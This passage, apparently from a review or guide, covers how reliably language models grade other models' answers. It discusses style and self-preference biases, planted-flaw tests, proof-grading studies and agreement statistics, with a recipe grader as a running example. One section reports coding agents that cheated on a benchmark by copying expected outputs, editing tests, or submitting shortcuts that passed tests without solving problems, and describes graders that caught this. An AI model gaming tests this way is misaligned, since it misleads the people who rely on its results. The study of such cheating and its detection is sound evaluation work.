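| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cheaper combination | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Step-by-step reasoning | 58.0% | 65.2% |

These results come from a regression that accounts for the same questions appearing under every strategy. Under a simpler paired test, only the two gains from the combination remain significant, and the paper reports the two counts of significant gains in different places. No strategy clearly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. Flash with the combination had the highest agreement of any setup and cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison. However, its lead over Claude and Llama, which each reached 69.5% with the same strategy, is well within the margin of error.

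Agreement with humans and bias sometimes rose together. The combination of strategies that most improved Claude's agreement with humans also raised its formatting score from 0.68 to 0.73 and its length score from −0.12 to +0.14. Step-by-step reasoning cut Claude's formatting score to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, but it moved GPT-4o's length score from neutral to +0.26. No strategy reduced the preference for length in every grader. If the MT-Bench raters themselves liked longer or tidier answers, a more biased grader could agree with them more often.

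Running both orders can also reduce accuracy. On LLMBar, a benchmark that pairs a clearly better answer with a worse one that has superficial appeal, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points for three of the graders. Conflicting verdicts became ties, which are always wrong on such pairs. On MT-Bench, where human raters called 24% of the pairs a tie, the extra ties were often right. A developer can avoid this problem by sending conflicting verdicts to a person or a stronger grader instead of recording them as ties.

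Soumik recommends putting all answers into the same format before grading. For the recipe grader, this could mean removing bold type and decorative headings but keeping the ingredient list and numbered steps, which a cook needs. The study didn't test how well this works.

### When a grader prefers its own answers

Self-preference is harder to measure than a preference for headings, because a developer can't change who wrote an answer without changing the text. The simplest measure is how often a grader chooses its own answer over another model's, but a strong model may do this because its answers are better. If a grader chooses its own answers in 80% of comparisons and an impartial expert would also choose them 80% of the time, there is no bias.

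In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this confusion by comparing only answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The team treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, once in each order, and the team counted a win only when the model chose its own answer both times.

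The team also measured how often the same grader chose a designated answer when neither answer was its own. The bias is the difference between the two rates:

$$\beta = \rho_{\text{own}} - \rho_{\text{others}}$$

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of comparisons and the designated answer in 43.4%, which gives a bias of +0.307. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3% and the designated answer in 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had a bias close to zero.

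Yang and colleagues also checked whether each model could recognise a clearly better answer. Of the 13 that did so at least 80% of the time, six had a bias above +0.08, four were below −0.08, and three fell in between. Good graders therefore weren't always neutral, nor did they always favour themselves, although the paper emphasises the strong models that did. Some strong reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, did little better than chance on this check. The prompt allowed only a single-letter answer, which may not have suited them.

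The method depends on the answers being equal in quality. When the two scoring models marked the same answer, their scores differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the gap the team treated as negligible. Three human experts who grouped answers by quality agreed with the method on 79.8% of pairs, which is reasonable for close cases, but some answers treated as equal may still differ in quality.

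The subtraction mainly corrects for how often a grader sticks to its verdict when the order of the answers changes, because the baseline averages over other models' answers regardless of their style. Yang and colleagues argue that it cancels out general preferences for length and style, but a grader that likes long answers and also writes them would still show a positive bias. The figures are better read as the advantage of a model's own answers, whatever the reason, than as evidence that the model recognises its own writing.

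Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a different control. On questions where the grader's own answer was wrong, or worse than the alternative, they measured the probability that it voted for that answer. They then measured again with the grader's answer replaced by another model's answer that was also wrong or worse. A grader that errs only because the question is hard should make the same mistake in both cases, so only the extra support for its own answer counts as self-preference.

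| Grader and test | Support for its own worse answer | Extra support compared with another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, general instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general instructions | 39.1% | 6.8 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reading comprehension | 30.0% | −6.5 points |

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments of four earlier papers with this control, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Much of what those papers measured was therefore poor grading of hard questions. Some self-preference remained, as with Gemma, but a model can show it without recognising its own writing. If a model wrongly computes the answer as 12, it will tend to prefer a response that says 12, and its own response is more likely to say 12 than another model's wrong response.

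A medical study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), compared the rank that each grader gave its own answer with the rank that outside graders gave the same answer. Every grader ranked its own answer higher, by 0.32 to 2.94 places. Ranks are easier to compare than raw scores, because half a point from a generous grader doesn't mean the same as half a point from a strict one. Using raw scores or win rates instead changed which graders appeared most biased. The choice of measure could also help explain why every grader in this study favoured itself while nearly half of those in Yang and colleagues' study did the opposite, though the models and questions differed too.

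For graders that do favour their own outputs, Yang and colleagues had the grader pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. They tested only four models, and more than half of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. Asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

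### Machine writing against human writing

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) studied hiring, where a grader's preference for its own style could keep someone from getting a job. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common, removed the summary at the top of each one, and had language models write a new summary from the rest of the résumé. The grader saw only the two summaries and chose the one it rated stronger. Both described the same person, and the team asked the models to stay within the typical length range of the human summaries.

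The new summaries may still have been better written than the human ones, so Xu and colleagues controlled for quality in two ways. They used a statistical model that accounted for features such as word count, tone, sentence structure and similarity to the rest of the résumé. They also had 18 people compare 30 pairs each without knowing who had written which summary. After these controls, the major models' preference for their own summaries over human ones was still between 67% and 82%.

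Those percentages are differences between two probabilities. In the statistical model, a preference of 82% would mean that the grader chose its own summary 91% of the time and an equally good human-written one 9% of the time. In simulated hiring, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified candidates with human-written summaries.

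The results were much less consistent when graders compared their own summaries with another model's. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own by 69% over Llama 3.3 70B's and by 28% over GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o and Llama had no consistent preference for their own. If GPT-4o strongly prefers its own writing to a person's but not to another model's, it may prefer machine writing in general. The controls also can't capture every aspect of quality, and the 18 reviewers, who came from an online research platform, weren't necessarily recruiters.

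Xu and colleagues reduced the preference for machine-written summaries by 17% to 63% with two changes. One was an instruction to the grader to ignore a summary's source and consider only its content. The other combined the grader's vote with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing.

The graders' preference for machine writing also appears in longer, more technical work. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recruited 105 people with experience of writing AI papers to compare anonymous literature review drafts on topics they knew, some written by people and some by AI systems. Their verdicts were converted into chess-style ratings, which placed the human drafts first. Machine drafts won only 23% of the matches against human drafts that had a clear winner.

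The team then had Qwen3-235B grade 500 of the same comparisons using a simple prompt. It rated GPT-5.2 at 2490 for overall usefulness and the human drafts at 310, which put the drafts eighth out of ten.

With the human drafts excluded, the grader's ranking of the nine AI systems matches the experts' except for two swaps between neighbours. The grader placed Qwen Deep Research above Claude Opus 4.5, and Qwen3-235B above OpenAI Deep Research. Both swaps favoured the grader's own model family, but the experts had rated each pair closely, so this could be chance. A developer who checked this grader only on machine-written drafts would have found little wrong with it.

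Zhao and colleagues think the grader rewarded machine writing for its fluency rather than its quality. They didn't test this by rewriting the human drafts in a machine style, so a difference in length, layout or something else could also explain the result.

Stronger graders came closer to the experts' ranking. With the same simple approach, the rank correlation for overall usefulness, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.47 for Qwen3-235B, 0.77 for GPT-5.4 and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zhao and colleagues also built LitJudge, which shows the grader how experts judged similar drafts, along with examples of research gaps from human-written reviews. This raised the correlations to 0.79, 0.95 and 0.98. For Qwen3-235B, the same number of randomly chosen examples gave only 0.63, so the choice of examples mattered. But experts usually preferred the human drafts, so a grader that sees their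 verdicts could learn to favour human-sounding prose, which would be a new surface bias in the opposite direction.

### Where the preferences come from

Researchers have proposed four main causes, and more than one could be at work in the same grader.

Developers train chat models partly on people's choices between answers. If people tend to choose longer and more polished answers, a model can learn to treat length and polish as signs of quality. Training could turn even a weak preference into a strong one. If raters choose the formatted answer 57% of the time, a grader that always gives the most likely verdict will choose it every time. This would fit the gap between the graders and the two people in Soumik's formatting test, but those people didn't supply any grader's training data. Training two graders on ratings that differ only in how often the formatted answer wins would test this directly.

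**Familiarity.** A language model assigns a probability to every word given the words before it. Perplexity summarises how unexpected a whole text is to the model:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity because the model generates it from tokens to which it assigns high probability. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), self-preference arises because low perplexity makes a text seem fluent and correct to the grader. This could also explain why graders prefer other models' writing to human writing, if machine text is more predictable to them.

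But familiarity can't be the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues generated every answer with settings that favour the most likely next token, which should have made each model's own answers highly familiar to it, yet nine of the 20 models favoured other models' answers. A stronger test would measure the perplexity of answers by many writers and check whether perplexity predicts the grader's choices regardless of who wrote them.

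A grader may favour its own answers because it recognises them. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could recognise their own output to some extent, and that models better at this also showed more self-preference. This correlation doesn't establish that recognition causes the preference. A model with a distinctive style would find its own work easier to recognise, and it might also prefer that style without knowing who wrote the text.

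The changes that worked on the résumés don't show whether the grader recognised its own writing or preferred a familiar style, either. The instruction to ignore a summary's origin came with one to focus on content, which could weaken a preference for style even if the grader didn't recognise the summary as its own. Adding other models' votes dilutes any preference those models don't share, whatever its cause.

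**Shared training data.** Developers often train new models on text from existing ones. Tech Times describes a problem called preference leakage, in which a grader favours a model that learned from the output of the grader or a related model. The grader then rewards a style it helped to create. This is hard to detect from outside because most developers don't disclose their training data.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that both the style of the answers and the data used in the later stages of a grader's training affected its self-preference. This is evidence that training data contributes to the bias, but it doesn't show how much of a particular grader's bias comes from data it shares with the model it is grading. Yang and colleagues also couldn't separate a grader's preference for its own answers from a preference for answers from its model family.

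The cause matters when choosing a grader. If the recipe grader favours its own writing because it can tell the writing is its own, having an unrelated model grade the recipes should solve the problem. If models share a preference for machine writing, an unrelated grader may make the same mistake. In LitReview Arena, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, which come from different companies, agreed on overall usefulness about 75% of the time, while Qwen3-235B agreed with the experts only 61% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 86% of the time.

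## Why graders miss errors in fluent answers

A test for surface bias changes how an answer looks without changing its content. In a planted-flaw test, the developer instead inserts a known error into a good answer, keeps the length, layout and tone the same, and checks whether the score falls.

### How to run a planted-flaw test

1. Collect answers that a competent person considers good. If an answer already contains mistakes, its score reveals little about the planted one.
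2. Copy each answer and insert one error of a known kind, such as a wrong number, a missing step or a contradiction.
3. Have someone who knows the subject confirm that the error is there and deserves a lower score.
4. Make harmless copies as well, for example by rewording a sentence or converting a unit.
5. Grade every version separately with the same prompt.
6. Report the results for each kind of error beside the results for the harmless copies.

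The harmless copies are controls, because scores also move for reasons that have nothing to do with errors. A grader that marks down 60% of flawed copies looks useful until the developer finds that it marks down 55% of harmless ones too. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives a fairer measure of detection for errors of kind $k$:

$$D_k = P(\text{score falls} \mid \text{flaw of kind } k) - P(\text{score falls} \mid \text{harmless change})$$

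A grader can lower a flawed answer's score and still let it through. If a planted error lowers a recipe's score from 9 to 8, the recipe still passes when the developer keeps everything above 7. A developer who uses the grader as a filter should measure the share of flawed copies it rejects, which is its specificity on planted errors.

*DHP Benchmark* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used a significance test instead of a count. The researchers damaged texts at the level of letters, words and sentences, and checked whether the grader's scores fell across the whole set. They converted the p-value to a "discernment score", $\log_{0.05}(p)$, so that 0.05 gives 1 and 0.0025 gives 2. But p-values shrink as the test set grows, so with enough texts, a grader that notices one error in five could easily score above 1. A developer therefore can't tell from this score how many errors get through.

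In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), graders also did worse when people had planted the errors than when a model had. The graders' agreement with the correct marks was 0.07 lower on 48 competition proofs with human-planted errors than on 48 with model-planted errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A test that a model builds alone may therefore be too easy.

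### GPT-4 Turbo's blind spots in 2024

In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested whether five graders, since replaced by newer models, could detect errors planted in answers. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the original answers and the altered copies, and people checked every alteration. Of the altered copies, 1,884 contained errors, covering 22 kinds, and 516 had only harmless changes.

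The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo reacted to a change when grading. In the first two rows, it reacted if it gave the altered copy a different score from the original. In the last row, it was given the original as a reference answer, and it reacted if it gave the copy less than full marks.

| Prompt | Writing errors | Factual errors | Ignored instructions | Reasoning errors | Harmless changes |
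|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation and score | 43% | 46% | 43% | 75% | 29% |
| The same with a rubric | 15% | 27% | 20% | 67% | 4% |
| Reference answer | 74% | 89% | 51% | 96% | 37% |

Without a reference, the grader missed most errors outside reasoning, including spelling and grammar mistakes that GPT-4 Turbo could surely recognise. Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude that the simple prompt worked better than the rubric because it missed fewer errors, but it also flagged more harmless changes. After subtracting the rate at which each prompt flagged harmless changes, the simple prompt scores 46 points on reasoning errors and the rubric 63. The rubric is also slightly ahead on factual errors and ignored instructions, and slightly behind on writing errors. The correction is rough, since it uses one pool of harmless changes for all four groups, but it shows that much of the simple prompt's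 apparent success at catching errors was noise.

Llama 3 70B's results show even more clearly why controls matter. With a reference answer, it withheld full marks from at least 95% of the damaged copies in every group, which made it look like the best grader in the study, but it also withheld full marks from 87% of the harmless copies.

In some misses, the grader described the error in its written explanation but gave the same score as before. The team found these cases by searching the explanations. Counting them as detections improved the results only slightly. The rubric's 1-to-3 scale left little room to deduct for a small fault, and extending it to 5 also helped slightly.

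### Planted flaws in 2026

In *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a RAND study separate from the one on rubrics, Dev, Sloan and colleagues built software that generates tests like these for any grader. They tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The bluntest test rewrites an answer so that the correct verdict reverses, which could mean turning a refusal into a reply that helps with a harmful request. Other tests change only the layout or resubmit the same answer unchanged.

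The table shows the share of items on which each grader returned the expected result, averaged over all four. FORTRESS tests whether models resist misuse that threatens public safety. The other two benchmarks are the harmful requests and school essays from the rubric study.

| Benchmark | Unchanged copies | Layout changes (three tests) | Reversed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS | 83% | 73–83% | 50% |
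| HarmBench | 68% | 50–62% | 63% |
| PERSUADE | 38% | 35–53% | Not tested |

On FORTRESS, the graders correctly graded only half of the reversed answers, although a reversed answer should be easier to spot than a subtle mistake. The test items may partly explain this result, since GPT-4o mini wrote them and the reviewers accepted all of them without edits.

Dev and colleagues also conclude that layout changes disturb graders more than wording changes. The essay results can't support that, because the graders did about as badly on unchanged copies. Each test used only 10 to 16 items per benchmark, so small differences mean little.

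The team also planted violations in 16 records of AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks. Most of the records needed human editing to be realistic. Three graders caught 14 of the 16 violations, and Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in this test, caught 11. On 16 records edited to meet the rubric, Opus wrongly objected to one and Gemini to four. A developer who tested the graders only on the planted violations would have preferred Gemini to Opus and would not have learned that Gemini also rejected more good work.

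In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a grader in four languages, with ten answers per language. The software damages a good answer by cutting sentences from the end, shuffling sentences, altering numbers, removing names, or adding repetition. The grader sees the original and the damaged copy side by side, in both orders, and should choose the original.

| Language | Chose the original, ties excluded | Same verdict in both orders |
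|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64% |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48% |

The grader was clearly worse in Swahili, and a developer who had checked it only in English wouldn't have known. But the first column makes the grader look better than it is in every language, because it ignores ties, and a grader that fails to see any difference will often call a tie.

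KC also assumes, without a human check, that every damaged copy is worse. This makes the test easy to run in many languages, but a shuffled list of tips may be as good as the original. Removing capitalised names can't work the same way in Hindi or Arabic, whose scripts have no capital letters. KC reports separate results only for padding, where the grader preferred the padded copy in 7.5% of English comparisons and 25% of Hindi ones. It doesn't show whether corrupted numbers were harder for the grader to detect than missing content.

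Small graders can also pass a bad reply and fail a good one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of rubrics and not the similarly titled paper by Zheng and colleagues, tested Qwen2.5-7B on 493 pairs of replies. In each pair, a model had written one reply to satisfy a rubric and the other to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B passed the good reply and failed the bad one in 37.7% of pairs, did the opposite in 17.8%, and gave both replies the same verdict in the rest.

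### Proofs that look right

A mathematical proof can be well written and still depend on a step that doesn't follow. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs that five models wrote for 272 university-level problems. Forty-eight experts marked the proofs from 0 to 1, with 0.9 as the pass mark, and passed 67.7% of them. Seven graders then marked the same proofs with rubrics that the experts had refined for each problem.

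GPT-5.2 Pro, which matched the experts most closely across subjects, still passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed (its false acceptance rate). Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of them, although it had the best average of the four graders on both safety benchmarks in the *Judge Reliability Harness* tests. Some of the failed proofs were nearly right, with an expert mark of 0.75, so not every wrong pass meant that the grader had missed a serious error.

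A grader's overall pass rate can hide these mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of all proofs, closer to the experts' 67.7% than any other grader. But it passed 39.6% of the flawed proofs and rejected 12.3% of the sound ones, and these errors partly cancelled out in the overall rate.

The errors also varied by subject. Llama's marks in combinatorics, where a proof often needs a newly constructed object, were 0.36 too high on average. In complex analysis, Grok 4's marks were 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues think graders in that subject penalised proofs for omitting routine steps that experts let a writer skip.

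Graders without a reference solution or marking scheme are most generous to the weakest proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that such a grader overrated proofs worth 0 to 2 points out of 7 by an average of 1.7 points. Of the 20 largest disagreements over marks, 80% involved proofs with sophisticated presentation but fundamental logical errors. Graders were also sometimes too strict, treating a long stretch of a proof as unproven because of a mislabelled point.

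To study partial credit, Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in particular steps of correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad, so that each proof lost a known number of points out of 7. They measured agreement using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Two human experts reached 0.76. No model reached 0.70 with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best model reached 0.53 without them.

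The team then tried a new way of grading, called MABGrader. The model first writes an argument for every possible mark from 0 to 7. It then acts as a judge and rates the fairness of one argument at a time. A standard algorithm for dividing effort between options decides which mark $g$ to examine next:

$$g_t = \arg\max_g \left[\hat\mu_g + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_g}}\right]$$

$\hat\mu_g$ is the average fairness rating of mark $g$ so far, $N_g$ is the number of ratings for that mark, $t$ is the round, and $c$ sets how much effort goes to marks with few ratings. The method therefore returns to promising marks without ignoring the others. The table compares it with a majority vote of 16 ordinary runs. A positive average error means the grader gave too many points on average.

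| Grader | Agreement: vote / MABGrader | Average error in points: vote / MABGrader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 / 0.66 | −0.62 / −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 / 0.63 | +1.38 / +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 / 0.57 | +1.81 / −0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 / 0.35 | +2.15 / +0.20 |

Forcing the model to consider low marks removed most of the inflation in two graders' marks but made Qwen's marks too low. The typical error on a single proof was still about two points or more, while the experts typically differed from each other by about one point. The method also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, which a new research problem won't have.

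Other recent proof graders have better headline figures, but on different measures. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the grader's average marks for 14 models correlated with human marks at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. Averaging can hide mistakes on individual proofs, and the paper still recommends that humans check individual results. In *ComBench* (2026), reviewers accepted 45 of 50 automatic marks in combinatorics, but they judged the grader's explanation along with its mark, so a persuasive explanation may have influenced them.

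Some teams check only the proofs that a grader accepts. In *LemmaBench* (2026), which uses research-level mathematics, experts confirmed 67% to 83% of the accepted proofs. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) accepted a proof only if at least two of three GPT-5.5 runs approved it. An author reviewed ten accepted proofs and found them all correct, but a sample that small is still compatible with a true error rate of about 25%.

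The share of accepted proofs that are correct also depends on how many of the graded proofs were correct. In Gonzalez and colleagues' data, about 83% of the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro accepted were correct, even though it accepted 38% of the flawed ones.

### Cheating that graders caught

Graders did much better in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), which gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems and let them read and edit the files that tested their code. An agent could cheat by copying the expected outputs into its program or changing the tests. The grader saw the problem and the final program, and classified the program as an honest attempt, a cheat, or a shortcut that worked only on some inputs.

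On problems whose tests accepted every correct answer, GPT-5 caught all the known cheating in submissions from two agents, Codex and Claude Code, and raised one false alarm. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes on these problems. GPT-5 did better than the hidden tests in three cases, catching Claude Code shortcuts that passed every test without solving the problem in general.

The evidence is weaker than it sounds. The two agents made 308 submissions, and the rates in the paper imply that only about four contained clear cheating on these unambiguous problems. The team mostly reviewed submissions that at least one detector had flagged, so they would probably have counted a cheat that every detector missed as honest work.

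The task was also easier than checking a proof. Contest programs are short, and a list of copied outputs is visible in the code. The prompt described the usual tricks to look for, and the grader didn't have to work out whether the algorithm was correct. About 35% of Claude Code's submissions on the unambiguous problems were honest attempts that were wrong, and finding those would have been more like grading a proof.

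GPT-5 missed two cases on the nine problems with faulty or overly narrow tests, where it was often debatable what counted as cheating. Gabor and colleagues also cite earlier work in which graders did substantially worse on large codebases than on contest problems.

### Four explanations for missed errors

Graders catch errors best when the evidence is in one place and they know what to compare it with, such as a calculation, a reference answer or a list of known tricks. They often miss gaps in long arguments, violations in long records, and omissions. In Zhang's experiment, GPT-4.1 overlooked most omissions when it checked only the claims an answer made. The 2024 graders also missed small language errors. The 2026 tests used too few items or didn't separate the kinds of error, so they don't show whether newer models have improved on each kind.

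One explanation is that the grader can't do the task itself. In support of this, Krumdick and colleagues found that GPT-4o's agreement with people dropped sharply on questions it had answered wrongly. If this were the main problem, a reference answer should help a great deal, and it usually does. In Doddapaneni and colleagues' tests, adding one cut the share of reasoning errors that GPT-4 Turbo missed from 25% to 4%. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) finds that a grader with a reference solution doesn't need a strong underlying model for pass-or-fail marking.

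Ospanov and colleagues found further evidence of this when they tried to train better graders. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on model-generated examples of flawed proofs with their marks. Its agreement with the correct marks rose from 0.02 to 0.35 when it had the reference solution and marking scheme, but only from 0.06 to 0.07 when it had neither. The model had learned to compare a proof with a solution, but it still graded very poorly without one.

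But a grader's inability to solve the problem can't explain every miss. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer to a maths problem it could solve. In the Olympiad test, even the best graders fell short of the experts when given the reference solution. Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini, did worse with the reference than without it because they failed to follow it.

A second explanation is that the grader judges whether the whole answer seems plausible without checking each step. This fits the polished proofs with basic errors, and it would mean that training a model on its own verdicts rewards convincing mistakes. Formatting explains little of the graders' leniency. In Gonzalez and colleagues' data, two graders gave higher marks to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting, but the correlations were only 0.16 and 0.17. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks showed no such correlation,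 and it still passed 38% of the flawed proofs.

If graders skip steps, making them check each one should help. *RefGrader* (2025) reports that a multi-stage grading process with reference solutions did substantially better than a single prompt, though the references may account for part of the gain. When the *LemmaBench* team had the grader approve every step separately, it became stricter, but it also rejected proofs for imprecisions that a mathematician would ignore. Without harmless controls, we can't tell how much of the added strictness came from finding real errors.

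The grader may also repair the error while reading. A person can read past a missing word because the intended sentence is obvious, and a language model may similarly read "tablespoons" as "teaspoons" where "teaspoons" would make sense. The missed spelling errors fit this account, but the grader may instead have detected them but treated them as too minor to matter. The explanations that described an error without lowering the mark are evidence for this second account, at least in those cases. None of these studies tests repair directly. A developer could test it by asking the grader to copy out the relevant passage before scoring it, because a grader that repairs the text should sometimes copy the corrected version.

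Finally, the grader may make the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer. If both treat a theorem as true of every graph when it holds only for connected ones, the grader will approve the faulty step however carefully it checks. Gonzalez and colleagues looked for a sign of this by testing whether graders favoured proofs from their own model family. After they controlled for proof quality, the effect was negligible, between −0.014 and +0.033 on the 0-to-1 scale.

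That result is evidence against beliefs specific to one model family as the cause, but it doesn't rule out mistakes that most models share, such as the confident errors of Perplexity's Decider, which the LLM graders in Rao and Callison-Burch's study usually repeated. Running the same grader again won't correct a shared belief either. In Ospanov and colleagues' test, a majority vote of 16 runs raised agreement by only about a relative 5% over a single run, though they had set the models to vary little between runs.

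*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes a more direct experiment. Three models answer questions from passages in which the researchers have changed a fact, and some answers repeat the false value. The same models then grade all the answers against the original passages, without being told what was changed. If a model misses the false value more often in its own answers than in the other models' answers, it is more lenient toward its own mistakes. But the models get the false value from the passage, so the experiment doesn't test beliefs they already held.

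### Testing the three recipe flaws

The noodle recipe has three planted flaws, and a grader needs different abilities to catch each one. To catch the peanut butter, the grader has to keep track of the user's request for a dish without peanuts and compare the last step with the ingredient list. All the information it needs is in the request and the recipe.

To check the chicken, the grader has to know that 55 °C is too low, which isn't stated in the recipe. If the rubric gave the safe temperature, about 74 °C, the grader would only have to compare the two temperatures. The salt is harder to check because the grader has to notice the unit, work out how many people the dish serves, allow for salty ingredients such as soy sauce, and judge whether the total is reasonable.

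To test a grader on these errors, the developer could start with 50 good recipes and make six copies of each, three with a flaw and three with a harmless change. Each harmless change is paired with a flaw and affects the same part of the recipe. The results below are invented.

| Flawed copy | Harmless copy | Flawed copies marked down | Harmless copies marked down | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
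| Last step adds peanut butter | Last step adds sunflower seed butter | 45 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 84 points |
| Chicken comes off the heat at 55 °C | 74 °C becomes 165 °F | 33 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 58 points |
| Two tablespoons of salt | Two teaspoons becomes 10 ml | 14 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 6 points |

This grader reacts to a change of unit that leaves the amount of salt the same almost as often as it reacts to a salt error. Without the harmless copies, the developer might conclude that it catches more than a quarter of the salt errors.

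The developer can then ask the grader to copy the amount of salt, state the amount per serving, and say whether it is reasonable before giving a score. If the grader copies "two teaspoons", it has misread the text or corrected it. If it copies "two tablespoons" and calls the amount reasonable, it has misjudged how much salt is normal, and the rubric should give a limit per serving. If it calls the amount unreasonable and still gives full marks, the scoring instructions need to say how many points to deduct for such a fault. Once the grader copies the amount reliably, a few lines of code can divide it by the number of servings and check the result against the limit.

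## Comparing the grader with human judgement

A planted-flaw test covers only the errors that the developer thinks to plant. To learn how a grader does on ordinary answers, the developer asks qualified people to rate a sample and compares their verdicts with the grader's. Developers often report the percentage of verdicts that match, but this percentage can be high even when the grader passes almost every bad answer.

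### Setting up the comparison

The sample has to contain enough flawed answers to estimate how often the grader catches them. If one answer in ten is flawed, a random sample of 100 has about ten flawed answers. If the grader catches one of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from under 1% to about 45%. If it catches 5 out of 50, the interval narrows to between 3% and 22%.

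The developer can find more flawed recipes by sampling some from weaker models and some written for difficult requests, such as dishes that avoid an allergen. The sample needs recipes the grader passed as well as ones it rejected, because any flawed recipes the grader missed will be among those it passed. Flawed recipes will be more common in this sample than in everyday use, so the developer has to correct any pass rate calculated from it.

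At least two people then rate every recipe. Each works alone, without knowing the grader's verdict, the other raters' verdicts or which model wrote the recipe. They also need to know enough to judge the criterion. An experienced home cook can tell that two tablespoons of salt is too much but may not know the safe temperature for chicken. A trial round helps find raters who apply the criteria properly. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) gave their annotators 350 practice tasks and required 80% accuracy before the real annotation began.

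Before looking at the grader's results, the developer measures how often the cooks agree with each other. If two cooks agree only 60% of the time on whether a recipe is practical, the criterion is probably too vague, and rewriting it may help more than changing the grader. The developer then compares the grader's judgements with the cooks' on each criterion separately, because a good average can hide a complete failure on allergen safety.

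### What each statistic hides

Suppose two cooks agree that 90 of 100 recipes are sound and 10 are flawed. The recipe grader passes 89 of the sound recipes and 9 of the flawed ones. It agrees with the cooks on 89 sound recipes and one flawed one, so its agreement rate is 90%. A grader that passed every recipe without reading any would also reach 90%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

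$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.90, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated. The cooks pass 90% of the recipes and the grader passes 98%, so by chance they would both pass 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882 of them and both reject 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002. $P_e$ is therefore 0.884, and kappa is 0.016 / 0.116, or about 0.14.

The table compares this grader with the one that passes everything and with a stricter one. All the numbers are invented.

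| | Recipe grader | Passes everything | Stricter grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound recipes passed | 89 of 90 | 90 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Flawed recipes passed | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.14 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Correlation | 0.19 | Undefined | 0.62 |
| Sensitivity | 99% | 100% | 90% |
| Specificity | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Pass rate compared with the cooks' | +8 points | +10 points | −8 points |

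All three graders have the same percentage agreement, but the stricter one catches nine flawed recipes and the recipe grader catches one.

The three graders have different kappas, but kappa doesn't show whether a grader is too lenient or too strict. It also depends on the share of recipes that are flawed. If half of the recipes were flawed and the stricter grader kept the same sensitivity and specificity, its kappa would rise from 0.59 to 0.80. A developer therefore can't compare kappas from samples with very different shares of flawed answers.

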